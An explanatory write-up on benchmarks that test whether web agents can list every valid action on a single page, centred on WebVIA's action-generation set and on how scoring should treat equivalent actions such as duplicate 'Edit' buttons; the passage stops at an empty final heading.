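# Testing whether web agents can list the valid actions on a single page

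## The task: listing the actions a web page allows

A web agent is software that lets a language model operate websites the way a person does, by clicking, typing and choosing from menus. Web agents are a type of graphical user interface (GUI) agent, a category that also includes agents for phone apps and desktops. Most web agent benchmarks test whether the agent can reach a goal, such as finding a flight. A few give the model a snapshot of a single web page, without a goal like this, and test only whether it can list the actions the page allows.

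The clearest example is the 87-sample Action Generation Set of the UIExplore-Bench benchmark. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) published it in *WebVIA* as part of a project on turning pictures of web pages into working code.

### The loop and the page state

A GUI agent works in a loop: it observes the screen, acts, and observes again. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one step of the loop as

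$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

where *g* is the user's goal, *o* the current observation, *m* whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps, and *a* the next action, which the model π produces from the other three. Commercial systems follow the same pattern. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting Claude models operate a desktop, the model requests actions, the developer's application runs them and sends back the results, and this repeats until the model requests nothing more.

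Xu and colleagues call the listing task action generation. It isolates one turn of this loop and removes the goal *g*. The model has to return every suitable action, whereas an ordinary agent would return only the next one.

The observation is usually a screenshot of the page as the browser draws it, the page's DOM (Document Object Model) tree, or both. The DOM tree is the browser's structured record of the page, in which elements nest inside one another, as when a form contains a text box and a button. From this tree, an agent typically gets an identifier, a text description and the coordinates of the box on the page for each interactive element, as in *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on business software. Neither form is enough alone. Bai and colleagues point out that screenshots lack structure, while DOM trees are often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what the browser displays.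 For instance, a button hidden behind a pop-up can still appear usable in the tree.

Xu and colleagues give the model both a screenshot and a DOM snapshot, and define the page state at step *t* as this pair. Their environment, WebEnv, opens the page in an isolated browser and captures all of it, including the parts a visitor would have to scroll to. It also extracts the DOM tree, marks the interactive elements, and stores an XPath for each one, which gives the element's location in the tree. When the model writes an identifier, WebEnv uses the XPath to find the element and operate it, so the model never has to supply a pixel position.

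Bai and colleagues cite a web-agent project whose raw DOM trees reached 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and another that cut more than 500 candidate elements to fewer than 20. The second system could remove that many because it had a task and could discard whatever looked irrelevant to it. In action generation there is no goal, so every working control is relevant, and a filter can safely remove only elements that nobody could operate.

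A page state also captures only a single instant, while real pages can change before the agent acts. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) criticize evaluations for usually assuming that the interface waits for the agent. In one of their comparisons, an agent succeeded 96% of the time when a correct response stayed valid until the agent acted, and 29% of the time when the screen could change in the meantime. A listing test cannot detect such failures because a stored page does not change.

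### Three operations

WebVIA's answers use three operations:

- `click[id]` clicks the element with that identifier.
- `enter[id][text]` types the text into it.
- `select[id][text]` chooses the named option from it.

That is a short list by the standards of web agents. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) has twelve operations, including hovering, dragging, pressing a key and switching tabs, and Anthropic's desktop toolset has 17 tools. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and explain that dragging and drawing would need exact pixel coordinates, which their identifier-based method does not provide. Leaving out scrolling matters less when the screenshot covers the full page. The lack of hovering is a more serious limitation because some menus open only when the pointer rests on them, and answers in this format cannot include that action.

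### One small page, worked through

Take an invented page from a recipe site. At the top are a search box, a "Search" button and a dropdown for sorting. Below them are three recipes, each with an "Edit" button. A stripped-down DOM tree for the page might look like this:

```
form
  [1] text box "Search recipes" (empty)
  [2] button "Search"
[3] dropdown "Sort by": Newest (selected), Oldest, A to Z
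list
  Lentil soup   [4] button "Edit"
  Pancakes      [5] button "Edit"
  Plum cake     [6] button "Edit"
```

On a first visit, a good answer under WebVIA's instructions has three entries:

```
enter[1][soup], click[2]
select[3][Oldest]
click[4]
```

The page has six interactive elements, but the answer has only three entries. Typing a query and pressing "Search" share an entry because they are two steps of one operation. Any reasonable query would work in place of "soup". The second entry must select an option other than the current one, because a valid action is one that can run and has an effect, and `select[3][Newest]` would leave the page unchanged. In the third entry, one "Edit" button represents all three, so `click[5]` would be equally correct.

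Even on a page this small, it is unclear whether some entries belong on the list. "A to Z" may or may not need its own entry, because WebVIA's instruction about duplicates covers near-identical components but not the options inside one component. It is also unclear whether to list `click[2]` when the search box is empty. Some sites respond to an empty search by showing everything and others do nothing, and neither the screenshot nor this tree shows what this site does.

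### Why WebVIA needs the list

Xu and colleagues were studying UI-to-code rather than how well models read web pages. Yang, Hong and colleagues, in *UI2Code^N*, define UI-to-code as translating screenshots of a user interface into executable front-end code, which runs in the visitor's browser. Models that work from a screenshot tend to reproduce only the look of a page. Their version of the recipe page would have three "Edit" buttons that do nothing when clicked. One screenshot has too little information because the editing window, the search results and the re-sorted list are hidden states, which appear only after someone uses the page.

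WebVIA begins with an exploration agent. At each page state, the agent lists candidate actions, runs them, and checks whether they worked and whether anything new appeared. It then repeats the process in the new states. Xu and colleagues call the result an interaction graph, which consists of the page states the agent discovered and the verified transitions between them. A second model receives the screenshots and the graph and writes HTML, CSS and JavaScript that should behave like the original. A validation module then tries a set of tasks on the new page, such as filling in a form, to check whether it does.

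Every later step depends on this list. If the agent leaves out `click[4]`, it never captures the editing window, the graph has no transition to it, and the second model has to invent the window or leave the button without a function. An unnecessary entry does less damage, because the agent runs it, finds that nothing useful happened and drops it. One "Edit" button is enough because the three editing windows differ only in the name of the recipe, so capturing them all would triple the work and give the second model almost no new information.

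Xu and colleagues trained their own model for this, WebVIA-Agent, arguing that existing web agents focus on single, predefined tasks and do not explore a page systematically.

### The prompt

The general-purpose models in the test all received the same prompt, apart from small changes of format. The prompt begins with the user's stated goal of checking "whether all interactive buttons on this webpage work properly". For a search box, for example, the model should enter a reasonable query, confirm it and expect the page to change. If several components are almost identical, the model should pick only one, and the prompt gives the example of a list of similar items that each have an "Edit" button.

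The model wraps each entry in a LaTeX box command, typesetting code that makes answers easy for a program to extract. Steps that depend on one another, such as filling in several fields and then confirming, go in the same box in order. Unrelated actions go in separate boxes, which are alternatives that each start from the page as it stands. The model must return only the answer.

The remaining instructions concern what happened earlier. The prompt has a slot for the elements the agent has already clicked, next to the slot for the DOM tree, and it refers to previous images of the page. If a new window has popped up, the model should choose only from the new part. If the current image is almost the same as an earlier one, the model should reply with the fixed sentence "All operations on this page are completed".

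Suppose the agent has clicked `[4]` on the recipe page, and a window has opened with a name field `[7]`, a "Save" button `[8]` and a "Cancel" button `[9]`. Under these rules, a good answer is now `enter[7][Red lentil soup], click[8]` in one box and `click[9]` in another. The sorting dropdown may still be visible and working, but it no longer belongs in the list. If the agent then clicks "Cancel" and the original page returns, every control on it works as before, but the correct reply is the fixed sentence, with no actions.

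The model receives some history as well as the current page, and the correct list depends on both. It is unclear how much history the models received in the 87 test samples. Xu and colleagues describe each sample as an image and a DOM tree, but the entries in their training data also include the earlier steps. This matters because a model given earlier steps could name a control that works and still be wrong, whereas without them the task is close to just reading the page.

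The model card for the released model, zai-org's *WebVIA-Agent*, gives a shorter, two-sentence version of the instructions. This version keeps the ban on clicking similar buttons again and adds a rule to leave out buttons obscured by something on the page.

### Two neighbouring tasks

Researchers more often use single pages to test two other abilities, which are easy to confuse with action generation because the answers can look alike.

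In next-action prediction, the model has to choose what to do next to reach a user's goal. Its usual input, as Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *UI-TARS*, is a task description, the current screenshot and the previous actions. Mind2Web, a widely used collection of web tasks, works this way. If the model gets the recipe page and the goal "make the pancakes serve six people", the right answer is `click[5]`. The model has to infer that "Edit" probably leads to the number of servings, since nothing on the page mentions servings. It also has to choose the right one of the three "Edit" buttons, because `click[4]`, though a valid entry in the list of actions, opens the wrong recipe.

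In grounding, the instruction already names the target, such as "click the Edit button next to Pancakes", so the model has to find the target but doesn't have to infer it. If the page has identifiers, the answer is again `[5]`. If the model gets only a screenshot, the answer is a point, and Qin and colleagues note that benchmarks usually count it as correct if it falls inside the box around the target element. A model can do well at grounding without knowing what other actions the page allows.

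The number of actions in an answer doesn't reliably show which task a model is doing. Many agents return one action per turn, including the browser agent *Probe to Act* (2026), whose prompt allows only one at a time, and the agent that *WebUIProof* (2026) uses to try out generated web pages. But Anthropic's tool lets the model send a batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. These actions are steps along one path, and if one fails, the application must not run the rest. They correspond to the contents of a single box in WebVIA's format. The other boxes hold paths that a user with a different purpose might take, and a batch has no equivalent to them.

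WebVIA contains both kinds of prompt. When its validation module tests a generated page, the model receives the page and a list of tasks. It writes an action sequence for each task, using the same boxes and three operations as in action generation, and marks whether the task is complete or has to continue. The two prompts differ in that only the validation prompt includes tasks.

The 87-sample set in the WebVIA paper more plausibly tests action generation than grounding. Models are prompted for all the actions, human annotators checked whole sets of actions for each page, and the scores include recall, the share of the correct actions that a model found, which would mean little with one target per page. However, an appendix states that each sample specifies a target action in natural language, such as "click the Search button", which taken literally would make the set a grounding test.

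OpenAI's developer documentation describes a feature named Decisions for applications that already have a list of every allowed action with its complete arguments, so the model only selects one. An ordinary web page comes with no such list, and the task here is to produce it.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2025 share the name UIExplore-Bench. Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, most of them at the automation company UiPath, used it in June in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* for a test of how many functions an agent discovers in a GitLab site over 2,000 actions. Xu and colleagues used it in November for the benchmark that contains the 87 single-page samples. The two benchmarks use different pages, tasks and metrics, so their scores are not interchangeable.

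## What makes an action valid

To score a list of actions, a benchmark needs a rule for which actions are valid. So far, an action has counted as valid if it can run and has an effect. Researchers also use "valid" for weaker and stronger conditions, and the table lists five of them. For each of the first four, it gives an action on the recipe page that meets that condition but not the next.

| Condition | Meaning | Example on the recipe page |
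|---|---|---|
| Well formed | It follows the answer format and uses a permitted operation | `click[12]`, which fails the next condition because the page has no element 12 |
| Executable | The browser can carry it out on this page | `select[3][Newest]`, which has no effect because the dropdown already shows "Newest" |
| Effective | It changes something | `select[3][Oldest]`, which reorders the same three recipes and adds no controls |
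| Revealing | It brings up controls that were not there before | `click[4]`, which opens the lentil soup when the user wants to change the pancakes |
| Useful | It brings a given goal closer | `click[5]`, for the same user |

Every effective action is executable, and every executable action is well formed. Usefulness doesn't fit neatly into this order, because an action can be useful without being revealing. For example, clicking "Save" in the editing window may finish the user's task without bringing up any new controls.

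In *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play video games, an action is invalid if the model produces no usable command or uses a control that isn't permitted, such as a forbidden key. A permitted key press that does nothing in the game still counts as valid. *RewardFlow* (2026), a method for training agents, has a stricter standard. In an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent goes to a cabinet and then enters the same command again. The simulator returns "Nothing happens", and the method discards the repeated command as invalid. That check requires the action and the states before and after it, but a model in a single-page test is given only the state before.

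### Text games, where a simulator decides

In a text adventure game, the player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "open case". *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, software that lets programs play these games. It defined a valid action as one that the game's parser recognizes and that changes the game state. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands. As a rough illustration, the paper suggested that the parser might recognize 100 million of these, and that only about a hundred might be valid at a given moment.

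Jericho finds the valid actions by trying commands:

1. It saves the game.
2. It takes a command template, such as "put _ in _", and fills the blanks with objects it has identified in the current scene.
3. It runs the command and checks whether the game's object tree, an internal record of where everything is, has changed.
4. If the tree has changed, it adds the command to the list. It then restores the saved game and tries the next combination.

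The resulting list is close to an exact answer key. Some games store certain changes outside the object tree, so Jericho occasionally misses a valid action. The list also contains only commands that Jericho tried, so it omits any command involving an object that Jericho failed to identify.

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, call these actions admissible. They write the condition as $T(s,a) \neq s$, where $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. They used Jericho's lists to grade CALM, the Contextual Action Language Model, which proposes commands for an agent to choose from. For its main version, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on transcripts of people playing several hundred text games. They then tested it on 28 other games. At each step of a winning walkthrough, CALM received the last two game texts and the command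 between them, and proposed its *k* most likely commands. Yao and colleagues computed

$$\text{precision}(k)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\frac{|A_t\cap P_t|}{k} \qquad \text{recall}(k)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\frac{|A_t\cap P_t|}{|A_t|}$$

where *l* is the number of steps in the walkthrough, $A_t$ is the set of admissible actions at step *t*, and $P_t$ is the set of *k* proposals. They also measured how often the proposals included the walkthrough's own next command.

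With 15 proposals, CALM found about 30% of the admissible actions. With 30, it found about 10% more, but its precision fell. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because a model that must make 30 proposals in a state with ten admissible actions cannot exceed a precision of one third. WebVIA's format avoids this limit by letting the model decide how many actions to list.

CALM's recall is also low because it learned to imitate people. In the living room of the game *Zork*, Jericho's list includes "push rug", which uncovers a trap door and is the walkthrough's next command, but it also includes "throw rope at egg" and "open egg with lantern". People rarely try to throw the rope at the egg, so a model that imitates them will leave that command out and lose recall.

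Yao and colleagues suspect that leaving out such commands helps in play. On 8 of the 28 games, an agent choosing from CALM's proposals outscored two agents that had relied on Jericho's lists. On average, though, the same type of agent did better with Jericho's full list, earning 13.0% of the maximum score compared with 9.4% with CALM's. Listing every command that works is a different task from listing the ones worth trying, so a model trained for one will look worse when graded on the other.

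Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021), in *Modeling Worlds in Text*, tested whether a model could list every valid action at a given point in a game. Their dataset has 24,198 training examples from 27 games and 7,836 test examples from nine others, with an average of 10.3 valid actions per test example. The model receives the current text, a structured summary of the game world, the previous action and the actions that were valid before it. It must write the full list of actions that are valid now, and a command counts as correct only if every word matches. Their baseline reproduced 18.1% of the valid actions and had an F1 of 19.4%. They suggest that it learned common commands, such as "go north", before those specific to a few games.

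Those scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far stronger. The design is more relevant here because it is very close to action generation. The model gives a complete list for one state, with no goal, and is scored by F1. Even with an exact answer key, a model may be unable to work out the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the text mentions a locked chest, but the simulator's record also includes the sword inside. A list of valid actions can likewise depend on facts the player has not yet seen.

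### Chess, where the rules decide

In chess, the position determines the legal moves exactly. Every legal move also changes the position, so an executable action is always effective. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests whether models can list all the legal moves in a position, and accepts only answers that exactly match the set from a chess program. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on scored 97% on the group of 11 basic tasks that includes this one.

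A model can list legal moves well and still choose among them badly. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) asked models to list all the legal moves of a single piece. Each answer's score was the number of correct moves it listed, divided by the number of distinct moves in either the answer or the correct set. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.43. When gpt-oss-120b was asked for the best move on the board, 94% of its answers were legal. But on a scale from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, its legal answers averaged 0.66.

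Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, used legal moves to test whether a model could track the position in a game. They took 10,000 real games, cut them off after 5 to 50 moves, and had GPT-4o write out the resulting board from the list of moves. They compared the sequences of moves that were legal on GPT-4o's board with those legal on the true board. Precision was the share of sequences from GPT-4o's board that the true board also allowed, and recall was the reverse. For sequences of four moves, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest.

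Harang and colleagues preferred this method to comparing the boards square by square because a small error can change everything a player can do. If a model omits a king, more than 98% of its board may still be correct, but the position makes no sense. Similarly, a description of a web page can get every control right but omit the dialog covering them. However, the method needs a reliable, executable model of the possible actions, and Harang and colleagues warn that less formal domains may not have one.

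### Why web pages have no such oracle

Web pages are one of those domains. Someone could try to copy Jericho's procedure by operating each control, comparing the page before and after, and returning to the starting state each time.

The first difficulty is restoring the page after trying an action. Reloading can restore a self-contained test page, but a real site saves what visitors do, so a recipe deleted during a trial is still gone after a reload. The number of possible actions is also a problem, because a page has a limited number of things to click but a text box accepts any text. A search for "soup" may work where a search for "xyz" does nothing.

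It is also hard to tell whether an action had an effect. A rotating advertisement changes the page even if the agent does nothing. A "Copy link" button can work without changing how the page looks. Jericho similarly misses some changes because they are outside the object tree.

Xu and colleagues reduced these difficulties by training their agent mainly on synthetic pages. Their instructions for generating those pages required every button, text field and dropdown to cause a meaningful update. If a page follows this rule, seeing a control is strong evidence that it works, but controls on real sites come with no such guarantee.

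### WebVIA's criteria

Xu and colleagues apply different conditions at different stages. For the ground-truth set, human annotators reviewed actions proposed by several models and removed "nonfunctional, ambiguous, or nonexistent interactions". A nonexistent interaction, such as `click[12]`, is not executable. "Nonfunctional" presumably covers both actions that fail to run and actions that run without any effect. An action can work and still be ambiguous if it is hard to label. The rule does not require an action to reveal new controls or serve a goal. Roughly, then, an action is valid if it has an effect and is not ambiguous.

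During exploration, a separate verification step has three possible results for each sequence of actions that the agent tries:

- If the sequence failed to execute, the agent treats it as non-interactive.
- If it executed but no new elements appeared, the agent treats it as usable but explores no further from there.
- If it executed and new elements appeared, the agent keeps the new page state and continues from it.

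Sorting the recipes gives the middle result. It belongs on the list of valid actions, but it is a dead end for exploration.

This rule may cause problems on pages where the controls stay the same and only the content changes. On a calculator, pressing "7" updates the display but adds no buttons. An agent that stops there will never complete a sum, unless it puts the whole calculation into one sequence. Xu and colleagues report that WebVIA-Agent struggles with calculators. They attribute this to its training pages, which contained few interactions of that kind, but the stopping rule could contribute too.

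The verification prompt also requires the change to match the control. Clicking "Edit" should open an editing window, and clicking "Save" should keep the new values. An "Edit" button that opened a help page would be effective in Jericho's sense but fail this check. The model is also instructed to answer "No" if the screenshots are largely unchanged, so a working "Copy link" button would probably fail.

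### Hard cases

Suppose the "Search" button is gray until someone types a query. If the button has HTML's `disabled` attribute, the browser ignores clicks on it, and a DOM tree that includes the attribute shows that the button is disabled. But some sites only color the button gray and use a script to discard clicks. The click then runs but does nothing, and the only clue is the button's color in the screenshot.

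Some submit buttons work only after the form is filled in. If the name field is empty, clicking "Save" may bring up an error message, which is an effect but not the one expected from "Save" under WebVIA's verification prompt. WebVIA's format can avoid this problem because it can treat several steps as one entry, such as `enter[7][Red lentil soup], click[8]`. Jericho tests one command at a time, so it adds a command that needs a key to its list only once the player has the key.

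Clicking a text field may only give it focus. For example, `click[1]` puts the cursor in the search box, and the browser may draw an outline around it. Strictly speaking, the page has changed, but a model comparing the two screenshots would probably still answer "No" because they are almost identical. On some sites, the same click would reveal search suggestions, and the page state may not show this in advance. WebVIA mostly avoids the question because its `enter` operation already includes typing.

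A hover or a drag can't be well formed in WebVIA's format, but *Branch-and-Browse* has operations for both, so either could be valid there on the same page. A hover menu can also mislead a model that relies on the DOM tree, because the tree may already contain links that a person can't click until the menu opens.

The "Log out" action runs, changes the page and brings up a login form, so it meets every condition except usefulness. It can end the exploration if the agent doesn't have the password. None of the five conditions concerns safety or whether an action can be undone. WebVIA's prompt focuses on checking that all the buttons work, so it gives the model no reason to leave out "Log out" or even "Delete account". In Jericho such actions do no harm, because the program restores the saved game after each attempt.

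**An element behind a dialog.** While the editing window is open, the sorting dropdown is still in the DOM tree. If the window covers the dropdown, a mouse click at that position will hit the window, but a script that finds the dropdown through the DOM tree may still be able to operate it. Whether the action is executable then depends on how the test environment performs it, as well as on the page. WebVIA's rule about pop-ups excludes the dropdown from the list in either case.

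### What one page state can settle

A program can check whether an action is well formed using the answer and the list of identifiers. Checking whether the action can be executed usually takes more judgment, but most of the evidence is in the page state. The DOM tree shows whether the element exists and accepts the operation, and the screenshot shows whether something covers it.

Only executing an action can establish that it is effective. The DOM tree contains a button and its label, but the code that responds to a click is usually elsewhere, sometimes on a server. A model can often predict well anyway, since an "Edit" button on a finished site nearly always does something. In other cases, such as `click[2]` with an empty search box, it has to guess. Because WebVIA's ground-truth set excludes nonfunctional actions, its scores depend partly on such guesses.

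To decide whether an action is revealing, an agent has to run it and remember what it has already seen, since an editing window is new only the first time it opens. Usefulness depends on a goal, which action generation doesn't provide. Even with a goal, the agent may need several more steps to find out whether the action helped.

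## When two actions count as the same

A benchmark that scores lists of actions needs a rule for when two actions count as the same. The rule determines whether an entry in the model's answer matches one in the ground-truth set, the list of actions counted as correct, and whether two entries in the same list are duplicates. Precision and recall are ratios of counts, so merging duplicates or counting them separately changes the score.

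Suppose the ground-truth set for the recipe page contains `click[4]`, the "Edit" button for the lentil soup, and the model lists `click[5]`, the one for the pancakes. Whether that is an error depends on what "the same action" means, and researchers use at least three meanings:

- Same element: a button and the icon drawn inside it may be separate entries in the DOM tree, but a click on either one presses the button.
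- Same outcome: in many online shops, a product's image and its title are separate links to the same product page.
- Same kind of function: if a page lists five items, each with an "Edit" button, all five buttons open an editing window, but each for a different item.

Only the last meaning makes `click[5]` a match for `click[4]`.

### The second "Edit" button

WebVIA's prompt relies on that last meaning and does not specify which copy to pick, so `click[5]` follows the instructions. Xu and colleagues define precision and recall in terms of "correctly predicted" actions, but they do not publish the rule for deciding whether a prediction is correct, and neither their project page nor zai-org's model card gives one.

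The table compares two possible matching rules. Exact matching requires the same identifier. Group matching treats the three "Edit" buttons as one group and gives credit for any member. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated assuming that the model's search and sorting entries are correct.

| "Edit" entries in the ground-truth set | "Edit" entries in the answer | F1, exact matching | F1, group matching |
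|---|---|---|---|
| `click[4]` | `click[4]` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `click[4]` | `click[5]` | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| `click[4]` | all three | 0.75 | 0.75 or 1.00 |
| all three | `click[4]` | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In the second row, exact matching penalizes the model twice, because it counts `click[5]` as a wrong prediction and `click[4]` as a missed action. The model followed the prompt, yet it scores lower than a model that ignored the prompt and listed all three buttons. This may be rare, since models that work down the page probably tend to pick the first copy.

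The situation in the last row could be more common. The ground-truth set combines proposals from several models, and Xu and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. If one model proposed `click[4]` and another `click[5]`, both may have stayed in the set, and a model that follows the instruction to pick one button would lose recall.

Group matching also needs a rule for extra copies, so one cell of the table has two values. The answer with all three buttons gets full marks if the benchmark ignores the extra copies, and 0.75 if it counts them as errors. WebVIA's instruction to choose only once suggests the stricter rule.

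Typed text raises the same question. The prompt asks only for a reasonable query, so the model might search for "pancakes" where the ground-truth set has a search for "soup". *WebOperator* (2025), a search method for web agents, merges two candidate actions if their function name and all their parameters are identical, and it merges text entries if the text is the same after normalization. This would presumably merge "soup" with "Soup", but not with "pancakes".

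In *WebOperator*, merging also affects what the agent does next, because the agent adds up the predicted rewards of merged actions. Two equivalent candidates with rewards of 0.4 each merge into one with 0.8, which beats a different candidate with 0.5.

### Nested elements and the leaf-node rule

In *What's important here?*, Huq, Bigham and Martelaro (2023) tested whether Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, could find the element on a web page that mattered most for a user's request. They had to match elements that sit inside one another. On Walmart's site, for example, the search button contained a search icon as a separate element. If the correct answer was labeled as the button and the model chose the icon, an exact comparison would mark the model wrong, although clicking either would do the same thing.

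They solved this by comparing leaf nodes, the DOM elements that contain no others. They replaced the predicted element with all the leaf nodes under it, did the same for the correct element, and compared the two sets. The Walmart button and its icon both reduce to the icon, so they match.

This rule can give a model too much credit for naming a large container. On the recipe page, the form contains the search box and the "Search" button. If the correct answer is the button and the model names the whole form, recall is 100% because the form's leaf nodes include the button. Precision would be only 50%, but Huq and colleagues emphasized recall because their data had only one labeled element per example.

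The leaf-node rule also cannot match a product's image with its title, because they are separate leaf nodes and their positions in the tree don't show that they lead to the same page.

### Clicking to find out

The most direct way to learn whether two elements do the same thing is to click both. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) automated this for grounding in *Right Click, Wrong Box*. A click usually counts as correct if it falls inside the target's box, but they instead tested whether it had the same outcome as clicking the target.

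They write $o(s,p)$ for the outcome of clicking point *p* in page state *s*. For a target with box *b*, the target outcome $o_b$ is the most common outcome among the points in the box, leaving out points where nothing happens. The center of the box breaks ties. A click is outcome-correct if $o(s,p)=o_b$, and the points that meet this condition form the region

$$E(s,b)=\{p : o(s,p)=o_b\}$$

Box scoring uses the box *b* in place of this region, so it rejects clicks outside the box that have the right effect and accepts clicks inside it that do nothing.

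To find the outcome of a click, Yuan and colleagues built a probe that works in a real browser:

1. It moves the pointer to the chosen position, waits 120 milliseconds and records the page.
2. It clicks, waits for the page to settle and records the page again. If the click would open another page or send a request that could change data on the server, the probe notes the request and blocks it.
3. It gives the click a fingerprint, which is the first of these that applies: navigation to another page, a new window, a request that could change data, a browser dialog, a visible change to the page, or no effect.
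4. If the click had an effect, it reloads the page before the next one.

The probe avoids some of the difficulties of copying Jericho's procedure on the web. Because it blocks the request, clicking "Delete" deletes nothing, and every trial can start from the same page. It also watches the page while idle and ignores parts that change by themselves, such as clocks. It would still miss the effect of a "Copy link" button that changes nothing visible, and it does not type, so text boxes remain a problem.

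Putting the cursor in a text field counts as an outcome, so `click[1]` on the recipe page would have an effect by this definition.

### Outcome maps of two sites

Running the probe across a whole page produces an outcome map, which shows what a click at each tested point does. Yuan and colleagues made these maps for their own copies of Gitea, a code-hosting site, and Oscar, an online shop. The probe clicked nine points inside each element's box, one point just outside each edge, and points on a coarse grid over the rest of the screen. It made about 1,000 clicks per page on Gitea and about 700 on Oscar.

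A target counted as disagreeing with its box if another element had the same outcome, at least 10% of the box did nothing, or clicks just outside the box still worked. This was true of 17.7% of the 4,970 working targets on Gitea and 31.2% of the 1,224 on Oscar.

Most of these targets had an equivalent elsewhere on the page (15.1% of all working targets on Gitea and 27.5% on Oscar). On Gitea, for example, a user can open a commit, a saved change to the code, by clicking either its identifier or its message. Clicking a text field's label has the same effect as clicking the field. On Oscar, the equivalent targets were usually a product's image and title.

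The measurements were repeatable. When the probe clicked a random 10% of the points again after a fresh load, it got the same outcome 97.9% of the time on Gitea and 99.8% on Oscar. The percentages may not apply to other sites, since both sites have many lists whose items each have more than one link.

WebVIA's prompt does not clearly solve the problem these duplicates create for an action generation benchmark. A product's image and title look nothing alike, so a model told to choose one of several "almost identical" components could reasonably list both. If the ground-truth set has only the title, exact matching would count the image as an error.

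### How many rejected clicks were correct

Yuan and colleagues then executed the clicks of three strong grounding models, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The instructions gave an element's type and text, as in "Click the link '1.25.0'". Depending on the model, 18% to 21% of the clicks that missed the box on Gitea still had the intended outcome, as did 30% to 38% on Oscar. Counting these clicks as correct raised overall accuracy by only about two points, because most clicks had already landed in the box.

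The gain came from instructions that fitted more than one element. The table gives the range across the three models on Gitea.

| Elements that fit the instruction | Instructions | Correct by box | Correct by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, with the same outcome | 193 | 28.5–35.2% | 90.7–100% |
| Several, with different outcomes | 301 | 29.6–35.2% | 28.9–33.9% |
| Only one | 3,092 | 87.8–90.0% | 86.5–88.6% |

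The second row resembles the five "Edit" buttons. An instruction to click "Edit" fits all of them, but only one is the target, so a model often picks the wrong one and gets no credit under outcome scoring. In action generation there is no target, and any of the five would be acceptable.

The wording of the instructions explains some of the effect on Gitea, but not most of it. An instruction that consists of an element's text fits every copy of that text equally well, so Yuan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions as ordinary requests, such as "Go to the admin configuration page". Accuracy by box then fell by 10 to 16 points. The share of rejected clicks with the right outcome fell from 19.2% to 14.3% on Gitea and rose slightly from 34.0% to 34.8% on Oscar.

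### The ScreenSpot-v2 audit

ScreenSpot-v2, a widely used grounding benchmark, consists of screenshots, so a probe cannot click anything. Yuan and colleagues judged 360 rejected clicks from 11 models by eye, without seeing which model had made each click. They counted a click as equivalent if it landed on the target but outside the target's bounding box, or if it landed on another control with the same function. Two independent reviewers repeated the judgment for 60 of the clicks and agreed with each other on 98% of them.

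Yuan and colleagues found that 14.4% of the rejected clicks on web screenshots were equivalent (20 of 139, 95% confidence interval 9.5% to 21.2%), compared with about 1% on mobile and desktop screenshots. These figures exclude clicks they could not decide. They attribute the difference to how developers build interfaces, since web pages often offer several routes to the same action, while a control in a phone or desktop app usually has a single area to click.

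Across all three platforms, the share was 6.4%, so most rejected clicks were real mistakes. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. It tested ten models on five datasets, and 74% to 88% of the incorrect clicks landed on another element rather than the background. As an example of the possible harm, it describes a model that clicks "Pay now" when the user wants to review an invoice. According to Yuan and colleagues, *ConClick* estimates that at most 6% of the clicks on other elements are valid alternatives, although the two samples are not directly comparable.

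Zhang and colleagues also found that models often choose the same wrong element. This happened in 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, depending on the dataset. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that an element is equivalent to the target.

Even a small share of misjudged clicks can affect a close comparison. Yuan and colleagues estimate that crediting equivalent clicks would raise ScreenSpot-v2 scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. In the recent papers they reviewed, the median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size was 1.15 points. The correction also tends to be larger for better models, which make fewer real mistakes. Of the rejected clicks from the three strong models, 20.6% were equivalent, compared with 2.9% of those that came only from smaller models.

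Retraining the same model with a different random seed moved its ScreenSpot-v2 score by up to 2.6 points, more than any of these corrections did. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but it doesn't remove the error from box scoring, which undercounts correct clicks in every run.

### Equivalence in the training reward

If box scoring marks correct clicks as wrong, training on the same rule might teach a model the wrong behavior. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. One version was rewarded only for clicking inside the target's box. The other was also rewarded for clicking inside an equivalent element's box, which was possible for 313 of the 1,589 training items. They trained each version three times with different seeds.

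Crediting equivalent clicks made no consistent difference. On average, the two versions were within a quarter of a point of each other on all four test sets. On ScreenSpot-v2, the version with the broader reward had a statistically significant advantage with one seed, and the version with the box reward had an equally significant advantage with another, so a single training run could have supported either conclusion.

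The likely reason is that the model had little left to learn about duplicates. On 96 test items where several matching elements had the same outcome, the untrained model already reached that outcome 92% of the time. After training, every version always reached it, although it clicked the annotated copy only 27% to 29% of the time. The box reward seems to have acted as noise that averaged out. Yuan and colleagues recommend correcting the evaluation and leaving the reward unchanged at this scale, but they do not rule out that changing the reward could help with larger models or longer training.

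### Three "Delete" links, one dialog

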